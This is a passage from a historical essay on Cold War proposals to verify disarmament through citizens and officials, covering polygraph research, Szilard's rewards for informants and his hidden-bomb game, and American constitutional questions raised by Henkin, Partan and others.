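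Regular questioning might also make the test less useful. In one of Kubis's experiments, about a supposed leak of classified information, examiners detected both of a person's lies in 41 percent of cases during the critical stage. In the next session, they did no better than chance. Kubis's subjects had adapted within a day. Their responses might have recovered after six months, but the result gives reason to doubt that a second or third round of questions would be as informative as the first.

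A government could also try to train its officials to beat the tests. Orlansky reported preliminary experiments in which people who had received simple instructions sharply reduced the examiners' accuracy. He could not tell how effective training could become, or whether examiners could learn to counter it. He thought Soviet scientists were at least as capable as Americans in the relevant research. If a government trained all ten people who knew about a violation, all ten tests might fail together, so questioning several people would help much less.

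Orlansky raised another difficulty that better equipment might not solve. He expected the polygraph to work best when the examiner and the person answering had the same rules about lying. A leader who thought it right to deceive foreigners for the good of the country might show no sign of deception. Melman expected the people running a secret weapons program to hold this view.

### What Orlansky recommended

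Orlansky treated knowledge detection as a possible addition to physical inspection. He thought it needed more research before anyone could decide whether to use it. The government was spending about $100,000 a year on lie-detection research, mostly on improving existing equipment. He recommended spending about $500,000 a year for several years.

He wanted researchers to find out how often examiners were right in their everyday work, whether different examiners reached the same conclusion from the same record, and which bodily responses were useful. For arms control, they would also have to study people of other languages, cultures and political systems. He suggested asking standard questions, perhaps on tape, using portable equipment that could test several people at once, and analyzing the results by computer. Standard questions would make it easier to compare an official's responses with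 those of colleagues, which the search for several matching leads requires.

The Soviet Union had resisted physical inspection, and Orlansky saw no evidence that it would like non-physical inspection any better. At the 1960 trial of Francis Gary Powers, the American pilot whose U-2 spy plane had come down in the Soviet Union, the deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court called lie detectors loathsome to Soviet legal ideals. Orlansky took the remark from Bohn's 1961 chapter, so Bohn evidently knew of the objection.

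### Congress and the press

Americans were becoming suspicious of the polygraph too. In April 1964 a subcommittee led by John Moss, a California Democrat, began hearings on its use by the federal government. The record, in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Use of Polygraphs as 'Lie Detectors' by the Federal Government* (1964), opens with the results of a survey of 58 departments and agencies. Nineteen had used polygraphs in the previous fiscal year, and together they owned 512 machines and employed 639 examiners.

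Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who had requested the investigation, objected mainly that the tests invaded people's privacy. He described an examiner asking a 17-year-old applicant for a government job about her sex life, and called the mind "the most private of all sanctuaries". Gallagher was talking about Americans applying for ordinary jobs, but knowledge detection would have involved similar examinations, and foreigners would have conducted the examinations of Americans.

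Other members doubted that the machine did anything. Henry Reuss of Wisconsin said a box with whirring noises and lights would have the same psychological effect on the person taking the test. Moss was troubled by the examiners' training, which lasted seven weeks in the Army and as little as five days in the Navy. In March 1965 the full committee concluded that there was no such thing as a lie detector, human or mechanical.

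Meisler, who covered the hearings, mentioned the RAND proposal as one of the more extreme uses suggested for polygraphs. In his version, the United States would periodically test high Soviet officials. He left out the idea Orlansky found most promising, which was to compare many people's responses and then inspect a site. But his main complaint, that examiners were poorly trained and overconfident, would also apply to an inspectorate. An inspectorate would have needed examiners who could work in Russian, and would have had to persuade governments to trust their judgment.

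Later research has not made polygraph screening much more convincing. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that tests about a specific incident, given to people untrained in countermeasures, could distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. The council calculated that if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of them would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed later research on the most common type of test. They found that the quality of the research had changed little and thought the council's conclusions still stood.

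## What would have moved informants to come forward, and who would have protected them?

Polygraphs could not reliably identify the people hiding a violation, so inspectors would still need some of those people to talk willingly. Anyone who did might lose a job, go to prison or bring trouble on relatives. Melman promised informants protection. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to pay them a million dollars each and let them leave the country. Portnoy later doubted that anyone could keep such promises if the informant's government was determined to prevent it.

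### Melman's promise

Melman promised informants automatic protection, which could include "temporary local security" and help moving to another country. He also thought that courts outside the existing national systems might have to deal with violations. Evan expected the inspectorate to create new "rights, privileges, and immunities" for citizens but did not list any.

Melman did not say who would guard an informant. His staff estimates for the United States include aircrews, photo interpreters and factory inspectors, but no guards. An inspectorate without police could shelter an informant in its own building, but the host government would control the streets outside. Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, took refuge in the American legation in Budapest in 1956 and stayed there until 1971. An informant's safety would have depended mainly on how other governments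 would respond if the informant disappeared, and governments that valued the treaty might not want to abandon it over one disappearance.

### Did Melman propose rewards?

*International Inspection* (1959), an article in *International Organization*, credits Melman's book with suggesting that an international agency would be more effective if it paid citizens for information about violations. The article objects, in a footnote citing page 39, that such payments would conflict with national ideas of loyalty and treason.

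Page 39 contains no such suggestion. It covers the duty to report violations and the inspectorate's access to broadcasting, and Melman's promise of protection comes on the next page. He does not mention paying informants anywhere in the General Report, and neither does Evan in the paper on the poll. Unless another contributor to the book proposed it, the footnote is wrong. The article is also imprecise about Melman's survey of the Columbia faculty. He asked whether people would "consider" a two-year appointment, and the article describes the 68 percent who said yes as willing to serve. It may similarly have misreported an offer of protection as an offer of payment.

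The mistake shows that people were discussing rewards by 1959, but not who first thought of them. Portnoy listed three works with specific plans for inspection by the people: Tom Slick's *Permanent Peace* (1958), Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's *World Peace Through World Law* (1960 edition) and Szilard's *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). He cited Szilard on rewards and resettlement, but only as an example, so one of the earlier books may have proposed them first. The Allied commission in Germany had already offered cash for information about hidden arms in the 1920s.

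Bohn seems to have relied on the law against staying silent and the offices for anonymous telephone calls. Portnoy credited him with both ideas, but not with rewards. Payment and asylum are also absent from RAND's summary of Bohn's 1960 paper, though a one-paragraph summary could easily leave them out. Anonymity would protect an informant better than any guard, but it is harder to combine with a reward, since the inspectorate has to know whom to pay. The inspectorate could solve this by giving each caller a code number for claiming the money later.

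### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard presented his plan in "The Voice of the Dolphins" (republished as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), a satirical story written as a history of how the world disarmed. In it, an institute in Vienna passes on the political advice of highly intelligent dolphins. In 1987 the institute invites American, Russian and Chinese scientists, all advisers to their governments, to discuss disarmament.

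The institute's opening paper proposes that any of the three powers could leave the treaty at any time without giving a reason. The treaty would not need to list the inspectors' rights. If Russia could not convince America that it was keeping its word, America would withdraw. Each government would therefore have to find its own way to reassure the others. The Russians say that after total disarmament they would admit as many inspectors as anyone liked. Most of the Americans reply that even unlimited numbers might not find hidden bombs if Russian scientists and engineers wholeheartedly helped hide them. One of the Russians then suggests a way to make those scientists and engineers report the bombs instead.

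The head of the Soviet government would explain to the people, by radio, television and newspaper, why the country had signed the treaty and wanted to keep it. He would blame any violation on overzealous subordinates who misunderstood Russia's interests. Citizens would have a patriotic duty to report it to the International Control Commission, Szilard's name for the inspectorate. The Russian government would pay the informant $1 million, and he could leave with his family if he preferred to spend it abroad.

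The Commission would keep offices in every Russian city. An informant could walk into one with his whole family and make a formal statement of what he knew. If the Commission decided the statement revealed a violation, the Russian government would immediately deposit $1 million with it. The government could get the money back only by proving the information was wrong.

Szilard's Russians expect most informants to stay in Russia. Those who did would report to the Commission every six months to show that they were alive and free, and would collect an installment of the award each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would violate the treaty, and anyone who reported it would earn another $1 million. This gives neighbors and even prison guards a reason to raise the alarm. Without it, the police could arrest an informant just after a visit to the Commission, which might not notice for almost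 six months.

In the Distributed Proofreaders Canada text, Szilard's passage promises informants permission to leave their country. Portnoy wrote that Szilard's offices would grant them asylum, a word the passage does not use. Permission to leave is weaker than asylum because it has to come from the government that the informant needs protection from. Having the family present during the deposition would at least stop the police from seizing them while the informant was talking. In 1958 Melman had already offered help with moving abroad, so Szilard added the money, the walk-in offices and the regular checks afterwards.

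The story also raises a problem that Melman did not address. As long as countries kept some weapons, they would have legitimate secrets, such as the positions of rockets they moved around on trucks to protect them from attack. An informant might reveal those too. The institute suggests putting international inspectors on every legal rocket, so that people would know a rocket without inspectors was illegal, and letting governments "inspect" informants as the informants passed on information. But people would be much less likely to report a violation with an official of their own government watching.

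Informants would be safest under nearly complete disarmament, when a government would have no military secrets left to justify watching them. But this is also when a few hidden bombs would matter most.

### The American version and the hidden-bomb game

Szilard's *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for a meeting of the Pugwash movement of scientists from East and West, described how the plan would work in the United States. The President would make the speech and pay the $1 million from his contingency fund. The award would be free of income tax, and currency rules would not stop the informant from taking it abroad.

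He thought this ought to work well in America, except that people would soon stop looking if there were no bombs to find. He was less sure about the Soviet Union. If its leader said that subordinates might have hidden bombs against orders, people might not believe that any Soviet agency would dare disobey. They might suspect a trick, or assume the leader secretly approved of whatever they had found.

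Szilard therefore proposed an alternative, a "game" in which the American government would hide some bombs and rockets. It would give each one to a committee of three to seven people, who could keep its location secret by lying, cheating and making threats. They could tell citizens that other countries were hiding bombs and that America had to do the same. They would receive a yearly bonus equal to their salaries as long as nobody found their weapon. Anyone who reported a hidden weapon to the Commission would receive a substantial reward.

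For each bomb, the government would give the Commission a sealed, numbered envelope containing a description of how the committee had hidden the bomb. The government would mix these with similar envelopes containing blank paper. When someone found a bomb, the government would have to identify the matching envelope. If no envelope matched, the bomb would be illegal. Other countries could open a random sample of the envelopes to estimate how many bombs were still hidden.

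Suppose 500 envelopes remain after a year in which the public found 100 bombs, all hidden at the start of that year. Inspectors open 50 envelopes and find descriptions in 10. This suggests about 100 bombs are still hidden, so a bomb has roughly an even chance of staying hidden for a year. If illegal bombs are just as easy to find and the public finds each one independently, the chance that ten of them all stay hidden for a year is (½)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A single illegal bomb would still have a one in eight chance of staying hidden for three years. The sample is small, so the true number still hidden could easily be anywhere from 50 to 150.

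The game would measure how often people report hidden weapons, which Melman's scheme did not. It would also make reporting safer, because someone who found an illegal bomb could plausibly claim to have thought it was part of the game.

But Szilard assumed that the government could hide an illegal bomb no better than a committee could hide one in the game. A government that wanted to cheat could hide the game's bombs badly, so that the public seemed more vigilant than it was, and save its best soldiers and hiding places for the illegal ones. The bonuses would encourage the committees to try hard, but the government would choose the committees. The government would also have to trust dozens of small groups with real bombs and permission to lie about them, which is a considerable danger.

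To protect people who looked for violations, Szilard also suggested that once America had no military secrets left, other countries could employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors. The government would not know their names and could not arrest them. The Commission would register them all and reveal a few names, chosen at random, each year, so that the FBI could watch those few and check that they were looking for weapons and not engaged in subversion. An engineer might find it easier to talk to one of these inspectors than to walk into an office that the police could photograph.

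### The talk with Khrushchev

Szilard met Khrushchev on 5 October 1960. By his own account, they discussed whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which America could rely on Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report violations to an international commission. Szilard discussed the subject further in private conversations in Moscow that December. He concluded from the meeting and the later conversations that the Soviet Union would give the idea "serious consideration".

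Szilard did not quote Khrushchev's answer, and he based his conclusion partly on the later conversations, so it is hard to know how much of it came from Khrushchev himself. Serious consideration is also far from agreement. Szilard asked separately whether the Soviet government would be willing to create such conditions and whether it could do so if it were willing. He had not reached a final answer to the second question, though he thought further study would probably produce a favorable one.

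Some public evidence supports Szilard's impression. Portnoy quoted a *New York Times* report of 27 September 1960, just over a week before the meeting, in which a scientist asked Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force. Khrushchev solemnly accepted on behalf of his government and said he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". The answer committed him to nothing, because there was no treaty to sign and nobody had asked about awards, exit permits or foreign offices in Soviet cities. But the report makes it less likely that Szilard misunderstood a polite remark. Portnoy thought the only way to find out what governments would accept might be to make them an offer.

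### Patriotism and pay

Szilard's plan would give informants a patriotic motive as well as a large reward. The leader's speech is meant to remove the conflict between loyalty to the country and loyalty to the treaty, since an informant would be helping the government against disobedient officials. This could work well if the violators really were disobedient officials, such as the group of officers in Melman's example, but it would work badly if the leader himself had ordered the violation. People would then have to decide whether he meant what he said, and they could be killed if they judged wrongly.

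Even an insincere speech might do some good. Portnoy quoted the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who thought the main purpose of a public campaign should be to commit governments to the controls and make cheating harder. An official with secret orders to build missiles would have heard the leader call such work a betrayal on television, and might wonder who would take the blame if the missiles were discovered.

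Money could persuade people whom speeches did not move. By Melman's cost estimates, a $1 million award would equal the cost of 100 man-years of missile work or half an intercontinental missile. If the award raised each person's chance of reporting from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a project that 200 people understood would probably be exposed, but a group of six would still have only about a 6 percent chance of exposure.

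The plotters could pay people too. Matching the award for 200 people would cost $200 million, half the price of 200 missiles, while matching it for six would cost only $6 million. They could also offer less than the award, because most people would accept less to keep quiet and stay safe. Rewards would therefore work better against large projects than against the small groups that were already the weakness of Melman's scheme.

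An award might also delay some reports. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard promised the money for a "major" violation, so an engineer who noticed a suspicious order might wait until the project was large enough to qualify. But if only the first informant received the money, colleagues who knew the same secret would have a strong reason to report it quickly.

### False claims

A large award would tempt people to invent violations. Someone with a 1 percent chance of fooling the Commission would gain $10,000 on average, which is what Melman allowed for a year of labor, including overhead. As a safeguard, Szilard would let the government recover the money by proving the claim false. But it is hard to prove that a bomb does not exist, and by then the informant might have left the country. People who badly wanted to emigrate might make a false claim just to get out.

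Punishing false claims would discourage honest people too, because a worker who has seen one odd machine part can't be sure what it is for. The Commission could instead pay only when inspectors found physical evidence. Someone might still plant evidence, but that is much harder than making up a story.

Portnoy thought that even without rewards, violators might send in false reports to keep the inspectorate too busy to notice what they were doing. He took some comfort from the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. It rejected about 95 percent of them without asking the accused government to comment, and only about 18 cases reached the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights. The Commission's record shows that an international body can sift many complaints, but its applicants had no million-dollar award to gain,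 and its staff did not have to find hidden weapons.

For arms control, Portnoy suggested sending each report to the representatives of a rival power, which would check it against satellite photographs and information from its spies. This might quickly weed out many false claims. It would also put informants in more danger unless the inspectorate removed their names and any other identifying details. Their government could accuse them, with some truth, of passing secrets to an enemy's intelligence service.

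### A government that blocks the exit

Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the opposition of a hostile government. Szilard had made the Russian government responsible for paying the award and letting the informant leave. If that government was behind the violation, it might do neither. Portnoy referred readers on Soviet emigration policy to *Disarmament Inspection Under Soviet Law* (1967), by the lawyers Harold Berman and Peter Maggs. Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to go abroad, and the Russian criminal code of 1960 made leaving without it a crime.

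A treaty could require each government to deposit money with the inspectorate in advance, so that the inspectorate could pay money into informants' accounts abroad whatever their government did. But an engineer who could not leave Russia could not safely spend the money, since sudden wealth would reveal that he had informed.

If the government stopped an informant from leaving or refused to pay, the other powers would have good reason to think the report was true and could withdraw from the treaty. Withdrawing might be enough to protect other countries, but it would come too late for the informant. People would foresee this, and many would stay silent.

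Even a government that let informants leave could punish those they left behind. Szilard's offer covered an informant's family, but probably not every brother, cousin and friend. His rule against arresting or shooting informants would not stop officials from dismissing a sister from her job or keeping a nephew out of university. Portnoy noted that both superpowers had laws that severely punished revealing national security information, and that repealing them would not remove the fear of informal punishment or of rejection by neighbors. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party had its own disciplinary procedures, which stood above the law.

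Portnoy did not think governments could silence everyone. Evidence that a government had suppressed informants would itself point to a violation, and the inspectorate could make informal spot checks on people who had reported. Governments would find these harder to prepare for than Szilard's six-monthly appointments, before which the police could coach a frightened informant.

Portnoy also mentioned an argument that the Soviet system would produce more informants than the West because it was autocratic. People who resented their government might welcome a chance to expose it. If so, permission to leave would matter most in countries whose governments were least likely to grant it.

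### Relying on people's interest in the treaty

Portnoy preferred to rely on a motive that no government would have to provide. He thought people would be most likely to report violations if they saw the treaty as good for their country and for themselves, and he cited Bohn's chapter in support. Both patriotism and the wish to survive could then encourage them to report. This would require that the treaty benefit every country that signed it and that people understand the danger of their own side cheating.

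This avoids the problems of payment and emigration, but people's interest in the treaty gives each of them little reason to take the risk. Everyone benefits if a report saves the treaty, while only the informant risks prison. An engineer who wanted the treaty to survive could reasonably hope that a colleague would report the violation instead, and if every colleague thought the same way, nobody would report it. Szilard's award addresses this problem because only a person who reports a violation can earn it.

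Portnoy also expected people to stay silent if new circumstances seemed to justify a violation, for example if they came to believe that the other side was already cheating. The inspectorate would then need to reach them with evidence that the treaty was still working. But to make the scheme easier for governments to accept, Portnoy suggested letting each government veto the inspectorate's messages to its people, so that nobody could use the messages to spread any ideology other than arms control. A cheating government could use this veto to keep the evidence from its own engineers.

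## Would American law have allowed it?

Most of these plans would have let foreign officials question Americans or enter their workplaces, and all of them relied on people revealing things that existing law might require them to keep secret. Melman left the resulting legal problems to a companion study by Louis Henkin, who had spent about ten years at the State Department. Henkin examined what the United States could agree to under its Constitution and, as Stein noted, called his book "a memorandum of law".

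Henkin first had to imagine a treaty, and Partan (1965) summarized his assumptions in *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*. The inspectors might be foreigners. They would have free access to all relevant military and industrial sites, and might also have the right to demand reports from officials, companies and individuals. Henkin found no major constitutional barrier to such a system, though inspection through people would need some powers beyond those he discussed.

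### The treaty power

The President can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), the Supreme Court said the treaty power covers any proper subject of negotiation with another country, as long as the treaty does not authorize something the Constitution forbids. Henkin thought armaments were clearly a proper subject, because other nations care how many weapons America has and may want to bargain over them. The United States had already agreed with Britain in 1817 to limit warships on the Great Lakes, and had accepted limits on its navy after the First World War.

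Congress could pass whatever laws were needed to carry out the treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, even though Congress might not have had the power to pass it without the treaty. But a treaty could not override the Bill of Rights, as Justice Hugo Black had written in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about military trials of civilians overseas. Henkin therefore had to check each of the inspectors' powers against the rights of the people they would inspect.

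Stein reports Henkin's view that an arms treaty would not stop Congress from later passing a conflicting law. The United States would then be violating the treaty, but American courts would follow the new law. Congress could repeal an informant's legal protection in the same way, although it would have to do so publicly, which would warn the other signatories.

### Searches and foreign inspectors

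The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. Henkin concluded that Congress could still let international inspectors enter any industrial site covered by the treaty at any time without a warrant, stay there permanently, and use force if someone resisted. But he thought that searching homes without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment. Stein considered searching homes extreme and unnecessary for effective enforcement.

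This falls short of the unrestricted access Melman wanted, but informants would narrow the gap. If a mechanic reported seeing gyroscope parts in a particular garage, inspectors could cite the report when asking a judge for a warrant. They would have no such evidence to justify searching garages at random. An anonymous call to one of Bohn's telephone offices would be less useful, since the judge would have trouble telling how the caller knew. Asking an American judge for a warrant would also take time and might alert American officials involved in the violation.

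Henkin's conclusion about factories is now less secure. In 1967 the Supreme Court began requiring warrants for routine inspections of most business premises when the owner refuses entry, though it later made exceptions for closely regulated trades such as selling liquor and guns. A missile plant might well fall under such an exception, but an ordinary electronics workshop probably would not, and Melman's specialists had found that physical inspection was weakest in ordinary workshops. Koplow (1988) warned that the Fourth Amendment limited the kinds of verification the United States could accept, just after the country had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that allowed more intrusive inspection than ever before.

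Henkin did not think it mattered much that the inspectors might be foreign. Under a 1909 treaty, a joint American and Canadian commission on boundary waters could already take evidence under oath in the United States and ask an American court to compel witnesses to appear. Congress had given similar powers to international claims tribunals in 1930.

Dennis Aronowitz reached the same conclusion in a later book. According to Green's 1966 review of *Legal Aspects of Arms Control Verification in the United States*, Aronowitz found nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from delegating inspection to foreign or international staff. He also wanted inspectors to have immunity from lawsuits, and suggested that the whole community might properly bear the cost of any harm they did. This arrangement would matter more if inspectors acted on tips from the public, because a malicious neighbor could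 send them to an innocent person's workshop.

The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* disputes this view of delegation. It objects that under the Chemical Weapons Convention an international secretariat would choose the sites and conduct the searches, and it treats this transfer of federal power as a deeper problem than the searches themselves.

### Could citizens be required to report?

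Henkin thought Congress could require firms in arms and related industries to keep records and report to international inspectors, and could punish anyone who falsified the reports. The duty Melman described was much wider, since it would apply to a truck driver or a neighbor as well as to a manufacturer. Henkin's conclusion about regulated firms does not settle whether Congress could impose such a duty on everyone, so a reader has to infer the answer from other law.

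A federal law dating from 1790 offered a partial precedent. It made it a crime to conceal a felony and fail to report it to the authorities. If Congress had made secret weapons work a felony, this law would have covered someone who hid the evidence. But courts had generally required an act of concealment, so a person who only kept quiet would usually not have broken it. The law also directed people to report to American authorities, which would have been useless if those authorities were behind the violation. Congress would therefore have needed a new statute, especially for Bohn's proposal to punish silence. Such a statute would probably have been constitutional for ordinary witnesses, but prosecutors would have had trouble proving that a machinist knew what an unusual part was for.

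The treaty might have created the duty without a statute. Partan explained that some American treaties are "self-executing", meaning that courts apply them directly to individuals as they would an act of Congress. The test is whether the countries that made the treaty intended this. A clause worded "every citizen shall report violations" would be more likely to pass than a promise by each government to enact a suitable law. But a treaty could not by itself authorize payments to informants, because under the Constitution money can leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it. Congress would therefore have had to provide the money for Szilard's million-dollar awards, even if they came from the President's contingency fund.

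Henkin doubted that a treaty could be enforced against people who had their own government's support. He wrote that someone who violated the treaty in collusion with American authorities "would hardly be prosecuted", and that the United States would not let other countries punish that person either.

Partan thought this treated the government too much as if it had one opinion. Some officials might support a violation while others opposed it, and a prosecution at that stage could keep the violation from becoming settled policy. He argued that Congress could allow international officials to seek court orders in the United States and even to start criminal cases. The Attorney General had always controlled federal prosecutions, but Partan considered this a custom that the Constitution did not require. Defendants would keep their usual rights because the trial would still take place in an American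 court under American law.

Partan's suggestion would help enforce a duty to report when the government itself was cheating, but it would also be highly controversial politically, because a foreign official could ask a US court to convict an American engineer for failing to reveal a US military secret.

### Could inspectors make people answer?

Henkin was most direct about compelled testimony, which Bohn's method would depend on. American law could already force officials and private citizens to testify in appropriate situations. Henkin saw no fundamental objection to making them testify before international officials, even with no Americans in the room if the treaty could not work otherwise. Keeping other Americans out would help an official who was afraid to speak in front of a colleague. The inspectors could issue subpoenas, and American courts could punish witnesses who lied or refused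 to answer.

But inspectors using Bohn's method would question many officials whom they had no reason to suspect. Henkin wrote of questions relevant to the arms control plan, and inspectors might have had to explain that relevance to each witness. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a labor organizer who had refused to answer a congressional committee's questions, because the committee had not made clear how they related to its subject. Under the same standard, inspectors might have had to reveal what they were looking for, though routine questions put to everyone would have revealed less. Henkin's reasoning also covers only what witnesses say, so it does not show that inspectors could force anyone to take a polygraph test.

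The Fifth Amendment creates another difficulty because it lets people refuse to give evidence that could help convict them of a crime. An engineer who had built forbidden missiles could therefore refuse to discuss them. The privilege does not cover evidence that incriminates only a colleague or an employer, so a secretary who had broken no law by typing a memorandum about the missiles could not refuse on this ground.

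Bohn's proposal to make silence a crime would have weakened his own method here. Once the secretary had failed to report the missiles, she or he could be convicted for keeping quiet after admitting to knowing about them. Almost everyone who knew of the violation would then have a constitutional reason not to answer the inspectors.

Stein reports that Henkin discussed immunity statutes as the way to overcome the privilege against self-incrimination. Under such a statute, the government promises not to prosecute a witness for the crimes the testimony reveals. The witness is then in no danger under American criminal law and must answer or risk jail for contempt of court. In 1956, the Supreme Court had upheld such a law for national security cases.

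Inspectors would lose little by giving up a prosecution. According to Partan, Henkin saw a control system mainly as an early warning of major violations, and much less as a way to punish them. If ten engineers know where a missile is hidden, finding it is well worth excusing one of them. But the statute would have to grant immunity automatically whenever inspectors compelled an answer. If the Attorney General had to approve each grant, a government that was hiding missiles could protect its secret by refusing. The treaty would also have to bind any international court that tried violations, because a promise from American prosecutors would not.

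People who wrote to the inspectorate voluntarily would need a separate promise, since nobody would have compelled them to testify. Melman offered informants protection but did not mention forgiveness for their own part in the violation, even though the people who knew most about a secret missile would often have helped build it. A legal duty to report could not easily replace such a promise. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense for a man accused of having an unregistered gun, because registering it would have exposed him to prosecution. Someone who had worked on a secret missile could have made a similar argument against a duty to report it.

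Harsh penalties might also encourage concealment. Partan described a 1964 report that Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on whether to punish officials who broke arms limits. Fisher thought fear of punishment might not stop officials from doing what they believed their country needed, but could stop them from telling anyone about it. He preferred to punish officials only if they disobeyed a tribunal that had already ruled against what they were doing. Partan agreed about unclear cases but would still have punished flagrant violations.

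### Secrecy and the "air of unreality"

An informant who kept every promise to the inspectorate could still have gone to prison for revealing defense secrets. The Espionage Act punished people who passed defense information to anyone not entitled to receive it. The Atomic Energy Act separately protected information about nuclear weapons, and Stein reports that it would have needed extensive revision. *International Inspection* raised treason as an objection to paying informants, but a treason charge was probably less of a danger than prosecution under the Espionage Act. The Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and an inspectorate that the United States had helped to create would hardly count as an enemy.

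An informant could argue that the treaty had changed the secrecy laws. When a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, American courts generally follow the later of the two, so a new duty to report could override an older duty to keep a secret. But the informant might have to make this argument while on trial for espionage. Congress would have needed to repeal or modify at least some of the secrecy laws before many people would have felt safe reporting violations.

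Congress would also have had to decide which mistaken reports to excuse. Protecting only correct reports would have kept people who were unsure from reporting, while protecting every honest report would have let some lawful secrets reach the inspectorate. Congress could have protected honest reports to the inspectorate while continuing to punish people who gave the same information to a newspaper or a foreign government. The inspectorate would then have had to keep those secrets from its own member governments.

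In a passage from his conclusion quoted in *International Inspection*, Henkin acknowledged an "air of unreality, redolent of Utopia" in assuming that even foreigners could freely enter American installations and offices. Such access might mean virtually abolishing security classification, security checks and prosecutions for espionage. The United States had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg only five years earlier for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

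The remark concerned politics and official habits more than constitutional law. Congress had passed the secrecy laws and could change them, and Henkin had already concluded that the Constitution was not a major obstacle. It seemed unreal to expect the government to agree. Under Melman's scheme, every employee with access to a secret would be free to decide that the treaty required its disclosure, which officials might find even harder to accept than opening their offices to inspectors.

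Stein, who taught law at the University of Michigan, found Henkin's constitutional case convincing and agreed that foreign policy, above all the Soviet Union's, posed the main obstacles. He also blamed American fears of losing military strength for the government's failure to produce detailed, technically sound proposals. But he thought Henkin could have speculated less by looking more closely at the inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which about seventy countries, including both superpowers, had accepted. He also wanted more than seven pages on the need for support from the public and from state and local authorities, a need Henkin illustrated with the failure of Prohibition.

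Public support would matter far more for inspection by the people than for the system Henkin had in mind. He expected arms control to be no more burdensome than the regulation of narcotics, liquor, firearms or "filled milk" (milk with vegetable oil in place of butterfat). He thought few Americans would even hear of the foreign inspectors. That might be true if inspectors only visited factories, but Melman's inspectors would have asked everyone over the radio to write to them. Prohibition is a discouraging precedent for such an appeal, because many Americans knew where their neighbors bought liquor and did not tell the police.

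## How did contemporaries receive the proposals?

Melman's book appeared in 1958, when there was very little to read on disarmament. Jerome Wiesner, who advised President Eisenhower on science, wrote in the 1960 arms-control issue of *Daedalus* that discussion groups in the Boston area had struggled for lack of published material, and that even the classified literature contained little on the substance of the problem. In the same issue, Feld called Melman's book the most comprehensive published study of inspection techniques. Anyone who wrote about inspection in the next few years was therefore likely to come across inspection by the people. Several specialists discussed it, mostly briefly and with some sympathy, but no government seems to have brought it into negotiations.

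### Loyalty and treason

The book came out in the same year as Henkin's legal study, a Senate subcommittee's report on controlling armaments, and the Geneva experts' report on detecting nuclear tests. At least one reviewer discussed all four together. In a review of *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, Stein called arms regulation under international control a central problem of American foreign policy.

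The 1959 article *International Inspection* focused more on the size of the task. It said that even the modest plans called for a staff and budget comparable to or larger than those of the whole United Nations, and that they would extend international authority inside national borders. Inspection by the people would extend that authority further than visiting inspectors could, because every citizen would owe a duty to a body outside the country. In the footnote that wrongly credited Melman with proposing rewards, the article also objected that paying informants conflicts with national definitions of loyalty and treason.

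The objection applies whether or not informants are paid, since an unpaid engineer who tells foreigners about a missile plant gives away the same secret as a paid one. Portnoy later stated it without mentioning rewards, saying critics might argue that no major power is prepared to let its citizens decide for themselves when they ought to be disloyal.

He replied that the secrets were losing their value. By 1971 satellites were photographing both superpowers, and neither could destroy the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack, so hiding details of their forces no longer gave them much protection. Deterrence even required each side to know roughly what the other could do. Finkelstein had suggested in 1962 that secrecy might be a diminishing asset, since American U-2 flights had apparently collected a lot of information about Soviet forces and satellites were probably adding to it.

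But Finkelstein noticed an exception that weakens Portnoy's reply. Missile submarines are safe because they keep moving and nobody knows where they are. A sailor who wrote to the inspectorate about a patrol area would reveal a lawful secret on which the balance between the two sides depended. Governments could more easily accept a duty to report violations if they were sure that people would report nothing else, but no treaty could guarantee this.

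### The arms-control specialists of 1960

Most of the contributors to the *Daedalus* issue discussed drafts of their papers with about forty other specialists at a closed conference at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 20 and 21 May 1960. Several substantially reworked their drafts as a result. Several people connected with the Columbia studies took part in the issue. Brennan, who had written the paper on missile tests for Melman's book, was the guest editor, and Fox, who had written the book's foreword, sat on the editorial board and contributed an essay. The editor, Gerald Holton, thanked Bohn, Henkin and Finkelstein for special help. Melman is not among the contributors or the conference participants Holton named. His absence may mean nothing, but he was attacking arms control as a military plan that year, and Bohn was clearly closer to the people turning it into a profession.

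Feld divided inspection into three kinds: physical inspection, record checks, and non-physical inspection, which relies mainly on people. He thus treated Bohn's and Melman's ideas as a standard part of the subject, alongside aerial photography and factory visits. Before an inspectorate could use the general population, he wrote, researchers would have to find out how far people felt loyalties beyond their own nation and whether anyone could strengthen them. They would also need a secure way to get messages out of a closely controlled country and a way to judge whether the messages were true. He wrote that practically no information was available on any of this beyond the "very preliminary" work in Melman's book.

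Melman had concluded that a combination of methods could make the chance of a significant violation negligible. Feld pointed out that this conclusion assumed, among other things, that inspection by the people would work. He wrote that one could dispute that assumption or point to the differences between American and Russian society. He still thought the book a "bold and imaginative first attempt", and gave Melman particular credit for drawing attention to non-physical techniques.

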